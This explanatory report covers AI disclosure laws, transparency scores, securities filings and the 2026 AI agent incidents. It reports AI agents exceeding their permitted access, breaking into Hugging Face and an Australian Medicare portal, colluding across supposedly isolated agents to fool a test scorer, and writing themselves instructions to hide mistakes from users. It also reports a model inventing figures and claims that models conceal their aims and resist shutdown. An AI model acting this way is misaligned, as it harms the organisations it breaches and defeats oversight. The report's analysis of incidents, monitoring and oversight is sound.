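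Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before internal deployment and show it to selected staff and relevant government agencies. The card would cover the system's capabilities, test results and safeguards. They suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. They addressed their recommendations to companies, but also reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of these texts, a court could read "deploy" to include internal use.

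The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings, usually voluntary. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage, and a government that receives reports may still have nobody able to do this.

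The Forum wants to protect its own members, the developers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, from badly designed reporting duties. It argues that a broad trigger for reporting would bury serious incidents under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. These concerns are reasonable, and a short first notice followed by a full report would address the last one.

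The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing, whereas Kolt and colleagues would have them reported to government. Under the Forum's agreement, signed in March 2025, member companies have so far shared information only with each other. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't name any in its brief. If companies share near misses only this way, they may learn from them while regulators don't.

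As in some other industries, one agency could receive incident reports while another enforces the rules. In American aviation, for example, pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, and a separate agency is the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers whether to separate these roles, among other questions, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

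### The laws compared

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check. The evidence should also help legislators decide what to regulate next.

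AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU adds a regulator with the power to demand documents and test models. Its AI Act sets companies' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Congress has passed no comparable law. The table includes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, because it would give a federal department much more direct access to the evidence.

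*Main disclosure duties for frontier developers*

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal Risk Evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Introduced, not enacted |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
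| The public receives | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar to California | Summary of the training data. Under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk | No regular safety report |
| Only government receives | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Similar to California | Technical documents on request, full safety framework and model report, incident reports | Code, training data and model weights, on request |
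| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No separate duty |
| Redactions | Public documents may omit trade secrets and details that endanger security | Similar to California | Public summaries may omit sensitive details | Not relevant to public reports |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day |

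A maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, would rely on licensed verifiers instead of sending the models to a federal department.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, which makes previously voluntary commitments enforceable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists what the framework must cover, including internal governance, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that redacts a public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons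 for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Companies still decide how strict their frameworks are, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that developers keep the promises they do make. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits.

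### What the laws require about internal deployment

An early version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they used internally. Legislators later weakened this duty, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers now send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. SB 53 also exempts the summaries from the state's public records law.

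The default interval is three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. In the invented release, staff used the model from day 1. A summary on day 90 would reach the state two months after the public release and nearly three months after the testers' finding on day 5. The system card that Stix and colleagues proposed would have reached a government agency before day 1, but the company would have had to update it to include that finding.

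New York's law largely follows California's on internal use. The EU's position is less clear. Most of its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market. Under the Code, the developer must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by then, with a risk assessment that is supposed to cover the model's earlier development too. But if a company never sells a model and uses it only for its own research, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act applies.

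Confidentiality keeps the details from attackers and from competitors who might race to match an unreleased model. But nobody outside the office can then tell whether the summaries are informative or whether anyone reads them. A legislature could let independent experts read a random sample of the summaries and publish an opinion on their quality without revealing the contents.

### The first complaints and a missing report

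The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied.

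The group could make this argument only because the framework was public. But the dispute depended on a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, and outsiders lacked the internal evidence needed to judge how independently the model could work.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. California decided that the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm,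 according to the Assembly analysis.

An incident like this, in which nobody died, is useful to a regulator because she can demand changes before someone does. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report serious cyberattacks, so a similar break-in by a model on the European market would probably have required a report. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their group had close ties to those it wrote about. One co-author now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

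Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune quotes an expert who thought stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI could want both stronger oversight and that advantage, and the content of any amendment will matter more than who supported it.

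Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's current design because its rules address demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That argument depends on the state finding out about risks that become evident at companies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives. The summaries won't include incidents below the reporting threshold, so a year with few entries could mean that few incidents occurred or that most fell below the threshold.

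California also has other ways to get evidence. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI may let the state demand internal documents through the court. But litigation is slow and concerns decisions the company has already made.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them. The AI Act does not require it to publish each request or the company's answer, so outsiders can't easily judge how vigorously it uses these powers. A regulator may achieve more by quietly obtaining the right document than by announcing an investigation, but the public has to trust that it is doing so.

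### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it makes public, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how it tests for risks.

*Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index*

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Change of method |
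|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, which could include information they had not published before |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | New items on data acquisition, use of models and monitoring, and several companies scored for the first time |

The averages aren't directly comparable from year to year. Companies did better in 2024 partly because the researchers asked them for information and let them add to what they had already published. The 2025 edition had harder questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the decline may be real, but the averages alone can't show how much.

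Differences within one edition are more reliable because every company is scored on the same items. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers scored finished in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. This fits the models of disclosure, in which a company publishes information until the harm to it from publishing more would exceed the benefit.

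A high score shows that a company has published something about an item, not that the information is true or the model is safe. IBM can lead the index without building the most capable models. The 2025 edition appeared before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, so a later edition will better show whether those laws have changed what companies publish.

### What investors learn about AI incidents

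Companies whose shares trade on an American exchange have had much stricter disclosure duties for decades. These duties are meant to protect investors, and the central test is materiality. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For something that might happen, such as losing a lawsuit, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

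Materiality depends on the company's size as well as the harm. A $50 million loss is 10% of annual profit for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $100 billion. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could be disastrous for a few people without affecting the share price.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often known AI incidents appear in securities filings. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, which is compiled from media reports, and found 307 that involved 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of important events from the following 12 months. They then sorted the incidents by the most specific disclosure they found. They fixed their main methods before the final analysis.

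*What companies' filings contained after 307 AI incidents*

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without a specific account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. In a mismatched warning, a company whose chatbot had leaked private data might say that chatbots can make mistakes. When companies did disclose an incident, it had usually cost them money or brought legal trouble. The property website Zillow reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its self-driving unit, Cruise.

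Larger companies seem to disclose a smaller share of their incidents, as one would expect from the materiality test. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for 254 of the incidents and substantively disclosed 3 of them. The other 16 companies disclosed 4 of their 53. With so few disclosures, the difference could be due to chance. There were also too few to determine whether companies disclose serious incidents more often. They disclosed 2 of the 42 most severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least severe.

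The main result is fairly robust. To test their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found no disclosures that the search had missed. Extending the search to 24 months did not change the result. They later decided that one of the three legal cases described the incident clearly enough to belong in the first group. That would make the split five and two, but the total would still be seven.

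However, the sample omits incidents that never reached the press, so the true share missing from filings could be higher or lower. The study also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies may have discussed incidents outside their filings, in press releases or on calls with investors. A low disclosure rate doesn't mean that companies broke the law, since many of the incidents were probably not material. The study is better evidence that investor protection law was not designed for reporting AI incidents than that companies are evading it.

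Since 2023, American companies have had to report a material cyberattack on a dedicated line of Form 8-K, the notice they file after important events. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) want a similar line for AI incidents, along with official guidance on which ones are material. They would also reverse a 2012 change in the law that lets large companies stay private for longer and so avoid public reporting.

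### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models could resist being shut down or act outside its control.

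The length of the risk section is weak evidence of candour, because companies also write risk warnings to protect themselves. Under American law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company therefore has good reason to mention every danger it can think of. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Semafor's business columnists had tried drafting an extinction warning in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

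Nothing a reader could observe would prove the warning about humanity wrong, because a risk can be real without ever causing harm. Adding a probability would make the warning more informative but not much easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and no investor can audit that estimate.

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the prospectus also states that Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that the company's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

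Someone with access to the company's records could check these claims. METR's staff are in a good position to do so because they have access to Anthropic's internal systems. Ordinary shareholders are not, but they can still use the statements to ask better questions, such as what share of safety research the models now perform and which tests have become less reliable. The admission about measurement seems the most useful statement for oversight, because the company is warning that its future evidence of safety may be weaker than its present evidence.

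Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Investors can compare that warning with the cover insurers offer. They can more easily check the prospectus's claims about revenue, large customers and voting rights, because accountants audit the financial statements and the company's legal documents set out the voting rights. Investors therefore get much more reliable information about money and control than about whether the models are safe.

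Warning investors of a danger once is not enough if the danger then becomes real. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had discovered a software fault that exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Investors sued, an appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic could face similar claims if its models caused a material incident and it kept describing the danger as hypothetical. This gives its lawyers a reason to ask about incidents when they otherwise might not.

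### Whether markets can discipline developers

Supporters of market discipline want investors, insurers and large customers to act on better information. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standard disclosures would let investors compare developers and charge the riskier ones more for capital. Insurers could set higher premiums for weak safeguards, and customers could require certain tests before they buy. These pressures begin as soon as the information comes out, without a regulator having to prove wrongdoing.

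Tomei and colleagues express the investor's side of this in a formula:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how uncertain it is, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion and then learn that it has a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe it out. The expected value falls to $99 billion, and *σ* rises from zero to about $10 billion. With a *λ* of 0.1, investors would value the company at about $98 billion. It would gain up to $2 billion in value by removing the risk and proving that it had done so, which could pay for a great deal of safety work.

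The argument's main weakness, as with lawsuits, is that shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much harm an accident does to other people. Perfect disclosure would not change this. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it to the expected return, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Liability rules and compulsory insurance could make the company pay for more of that harm, but insurers would then have to offer the cover that Anthropic doubts they can provide.

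Investors may also reward the capabilities that make a model dangerous. A test showing that a model can break into well-defended networks reveals a risk of misuse, but it also shows that the company's technology is powerful. Anthropic's listing doesn't suggest that frank warnings drive investors away, since buyers were expected to value the company at over $1 trillion despite the 93 pages of warnings. The price might have been higher without them, but there is no way to check.

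Worried shareholders have limited power at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters. They can sell their shares, but the company keeps the money it has already raised. A lower share price would hurt it later, when it sold more shares or used them to pay staff. Lenders and large customers may have more influence because they can refuse the next loan or contract.

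A disclosure rule based on materiality would also miss some of the most useful evidence. Strauss and colleagues want companies to report financially material effects rather than abstract capabilities, which would give investors clear and comparable facts. But a safety regulator would want to know the testers' finding about the hospital network on day 12, when it had cost the company nothing and neither investors nor their lawyers could easily call it material.

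## Who learned what, and when, in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The dates of these incidents make it possible to measure how long safety evidence took to reach the people it concerned.

Five dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the victim, a government and the public each heard about it. A developer can't conceal an intrusion it doesn't know about, so a motive to conceal can't directly explain the delay before discovery. That delay is a failure to detect, though the company may have had financial reasons to monitor its agents lightly. After discovery, someone at the company has the evidence and decides whom to tell, so a motive to conceal can cause further delay.

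*When each party learned of the 2026 incidents*

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though the victim already knew of the attack | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | 24 September, by the prime minister |
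| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | Not established | Not established | Not established | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| May incident (Google) | May | Not established | Not established | Not established | September, by Google after a press report |
| Cyber tests (UK AI Security Institute) | 25–28 July | By early August | Not established | The institute is part of the government | Early August, by the institute |

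Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, at least 91 days before the company disclosed it. Google confirmed its incident at least 93 days after it happened. Without the dates on which the two companies discovered these incidents, it is impossible to tell how long each company knew about its incident but had not disclosed it publicly. Google's case looks worse because the company confirmed the incident only after a press report, but it may have told the victim privately long before.

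The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests within about eight days. It had less to lose than a company because it sells no product and exists partly to find such behaviour. The tests also took place just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which gave anyone running similar tests a reason to check them closely. The institute's speed is a demanding standard for a company, but it shows that a public report can follow an incident within days.

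### Nine days to trace the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face was the first to notice. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system "earlier this week", in a notice quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reported that the company had gone to law enforcement. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company did not yet know which model had powered the attack.

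OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. When the companies compared their findings, they realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

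OpenAI learned what its agents had done nine days after the intrusion began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, so nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI itself knew.

The company could have stopped the agents much earlier. Its technical report of 26 August describes several warnings:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
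- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and noticed the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After an internal software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and restricted what agents could do with its replacement.
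- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed. The breach began four days later.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The failure to act on the message board looks like an ordinary lapse in escalation. Some responders knew about the board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it. There is no sign that anyone hid it from them. OpenAI attributes part of the difficulty to agents behaving in ways that fitted neither its safety nor its security procedures. It has promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

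Outsiders learned about these warnings more slowly than about the breach. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention the earlier signals. It described the agents' activity since May in a talk on 5 August. Willison's timeline of that talk includes the July crash but neither the team's observation in May nor the alert of 27 June. Both appear in the technical report, which came out 60 days after the alert. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary, and reconstructing the events took time, but it disclosed its agents' misconduct within a day and took another five weeks to disclose its own missed opportunities.

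### Whether incentives explain the weak monitoring

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the agents. One of them, which OpenAI used in its coding product but not in research tests, has a second model review risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI later ran this tool on records from the breach, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. The company had also monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to models in training and testing. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it already knowing what the agents had done.

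Developers have good reason to switch off blocking safeguards during a hacking test, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff. Monitoring still uses computing power, though, and it can raise false alarms and interrupt experiments. When OpenAI imposed stricter controls after the breach, it acknowledged that they came "at the cost of research velocity".

A company may decline to pay these costs without wanting to conceal anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring costs a developer $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance that its agents break into another company from 20% to 5%. A break-in would cost the victim $100 million and the developer $20 million. Monitoring would prevent expected losses of $18 million a year, but only $3 million of those losses would be the developer's. A developer that cared only about money would not pay for monitoring,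 even though the developer and the victim together would be better off if it did.

The events of July partly fit this account. OpenAI took strong action on 5 July, after the agents had crashed one of its own services, and the alert of 19 July also concerned damage to its own infrastructure. The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not set off the response. But a company's security tools monitor its own network, so this pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI cared less about outsiders.

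Incentives explain where the monitors were placed better than they explain the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The staff on call had an alert and a correct idea of its source, and they had no obvious personal reason to keep the test running. They probably misjudged how far the agents could go. A culture of fast research may have made stopping a test seem excessive, but the published evidence does not establish that.

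### Medicare: at least 29 days from discovery to notice

The Medicare case involved long delays both before and after the breach was discovered. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

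According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a search through billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. By these dates, the email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for at most 55 of those days and aware of it for at least 29. The elapsed time was just under 83 days, because the breach took place in the early morning of 19 June in Australia.

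Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reason for the later part of the delay at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to warn people even with only partial information. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on The Guardian's coverage, adds that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter.

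Wanting to check the facts was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and a fuller account later. Services Australia took the portal offline the day it confirmed the weakness, so an earlier warning would probably have led it to do so sooner. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

OpenAI also had reasons to prefer silence. It was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, and a company determined to conceal the breach could have sent nothing. The evidence fits low priority or excessive caution better than a plan to keep the breach secret permanently, though a wish to delay bad news could have contributed.

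OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took about a month to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack on it and had the name of an OpenAI server, so silence would have gained OpenAI little time. Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. This difference fits the view that companies disclose faster when others are likely to find out anyway. It could equally reflect urgency, because the Hugging Face attack was a week old and involved stolen credentials, whereas the Medicare intrusion was almost two months old.

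Two incidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If it published when it discovered each incident and when it told the victim, outsiders could check whether it took longer to tell victims who had not noticed the incident themselves.

### How the warning moved through the Australian government

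OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am Australian time on 10 September, to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, on 11 September. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September.

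The officials also considered who would control the news. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw press reports that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents, and asked whether the company would publish this one. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The next day, a representative of the minister suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

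The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on Thursday 24 September, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The government therefore accounts for the last 14 of the 98 days between the breach and its announcement. It needed some of that time to investigate and secure its systems. But the messages suggest that officials who hold embarrassing information also consider how its release will look, so giving evidence to a government does not guarantee that the public will hear it promptly.

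### What the inquiry heard

Altman declined to appear at the October hearing, and Kwon opened with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 to find other breaches and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. OpenAI had by then confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, but it knew of no further Australian cases.

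OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, which looked for incidents after the fact. It used about 7,000 dedicated processors and had some 50 petabytes of data to examine. Monitoring the agents as they worked would also have been expensive, but it would have given staff a chance to stop them.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it found any misaligned activity, it would tell the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Australian government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both companies said they would welcome it. The committee could not check either company's claim that it had found no more cases, because the companies own the records that could disprove it.

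### Six more incidents and a new timetable

On 16 September, eight days before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. According to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026), OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent.

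Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates of discovery, which make it possible to calculate how long OpenAI knew about some of the incidents before publishing them:

- 38 days for a research model that wrote unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, which OpenAI discovered on 9 August.
- 69 days for models that wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, discovered on 9 July.
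- 114 days for a model that used someone's exposed access key without permission, discovered on 25 May. The model was looking for earnings figures for a California county, and when it failed to get them, it invented them.

OpenAI originally planned to collect several incidents and publish them together, which saves effort and can show a pattern that one case would not. But the incident with the access key was a useful early warning, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also used credentials they had found online. If OpenAI had published the case in May, other developers could have searched their own records for similar behaviour. It may have told some of them privately, since the developers in the Frontier Model Forum exchange such information.

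Under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish an incident within six business days after it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes a slower track for incidents that involve third parties. The slower track makes sense because publishing a weakness before the victim repairs it would help attackers, but it also makes the timetable loosest when the agents have entered someone else's system.

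If the disclosure period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publicly disclose the Medicare breach by 20 August under the shorter target or by 28 August under the longer one. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and which track it belongs on. A deadline for telling the victim, counted from the day of discovery, would leave OpenAI less room to delay.

### What METR and Redwood could see

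The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face breach is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the three researchers OpenAI gave access, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

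*What the outside investigators could and could not examine*

| Subject | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | A small share that agents sent by other routes |
| Individual agents | About 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted | Small parts of most transcripts, and enough time to read them without AI help |
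| The model behind most of the attack | Its transcripts | The ability to run it, as OpenAI had deactivated it |
| OpenAI's records | Additional data when OpenAI granted a request | Direct access |
| OpenAI's staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to assess the company's investigation |

The researchers examined what the agents did. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Both periods begin after late May, so the researchers could not investigate why the observation made then went no further.

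Some dates in the table are better supported than others. Hugging Face independently established when it discovered and disclosed the attack. The dates on which OpenAI's staff saw warnings come largely from OpenAI's own account. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not tasked with confirming it. OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that made it look careless, so the ones it listed are probably genuine, but the list could be incomplete.

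OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report and allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

METR has since called for deeper investigations into the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these investigations would need, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Narrower early investigations would still be useful because they can give the public basic facts sooner.

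Elected officials also failed to get the underlying records. In a letter to Altman on 2 September, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested on 10 August and had instead referred him to its conference talk.

### Whether punishing disclosure would reduce it

If companies that admit to incidents face fines, lawsuits and hostile hearings, others may decide to say less. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that harsh treatment of OpenAI might lead developers not to invite outside investigators after future incidents, and that this concern influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their conclusions, but the footnote is evidence that an investigator's dependence on invitations can affect how it writes a report.

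The victim of the Medicare breach would probably not have found it alone. Suppose a developer discovers a similar intrusion and estimates a 10% chance that anyone else will find it. Disclosing it would cost $20 million in penalties and lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $50 million. The expected cost of hiding it is then only $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would stay silent.

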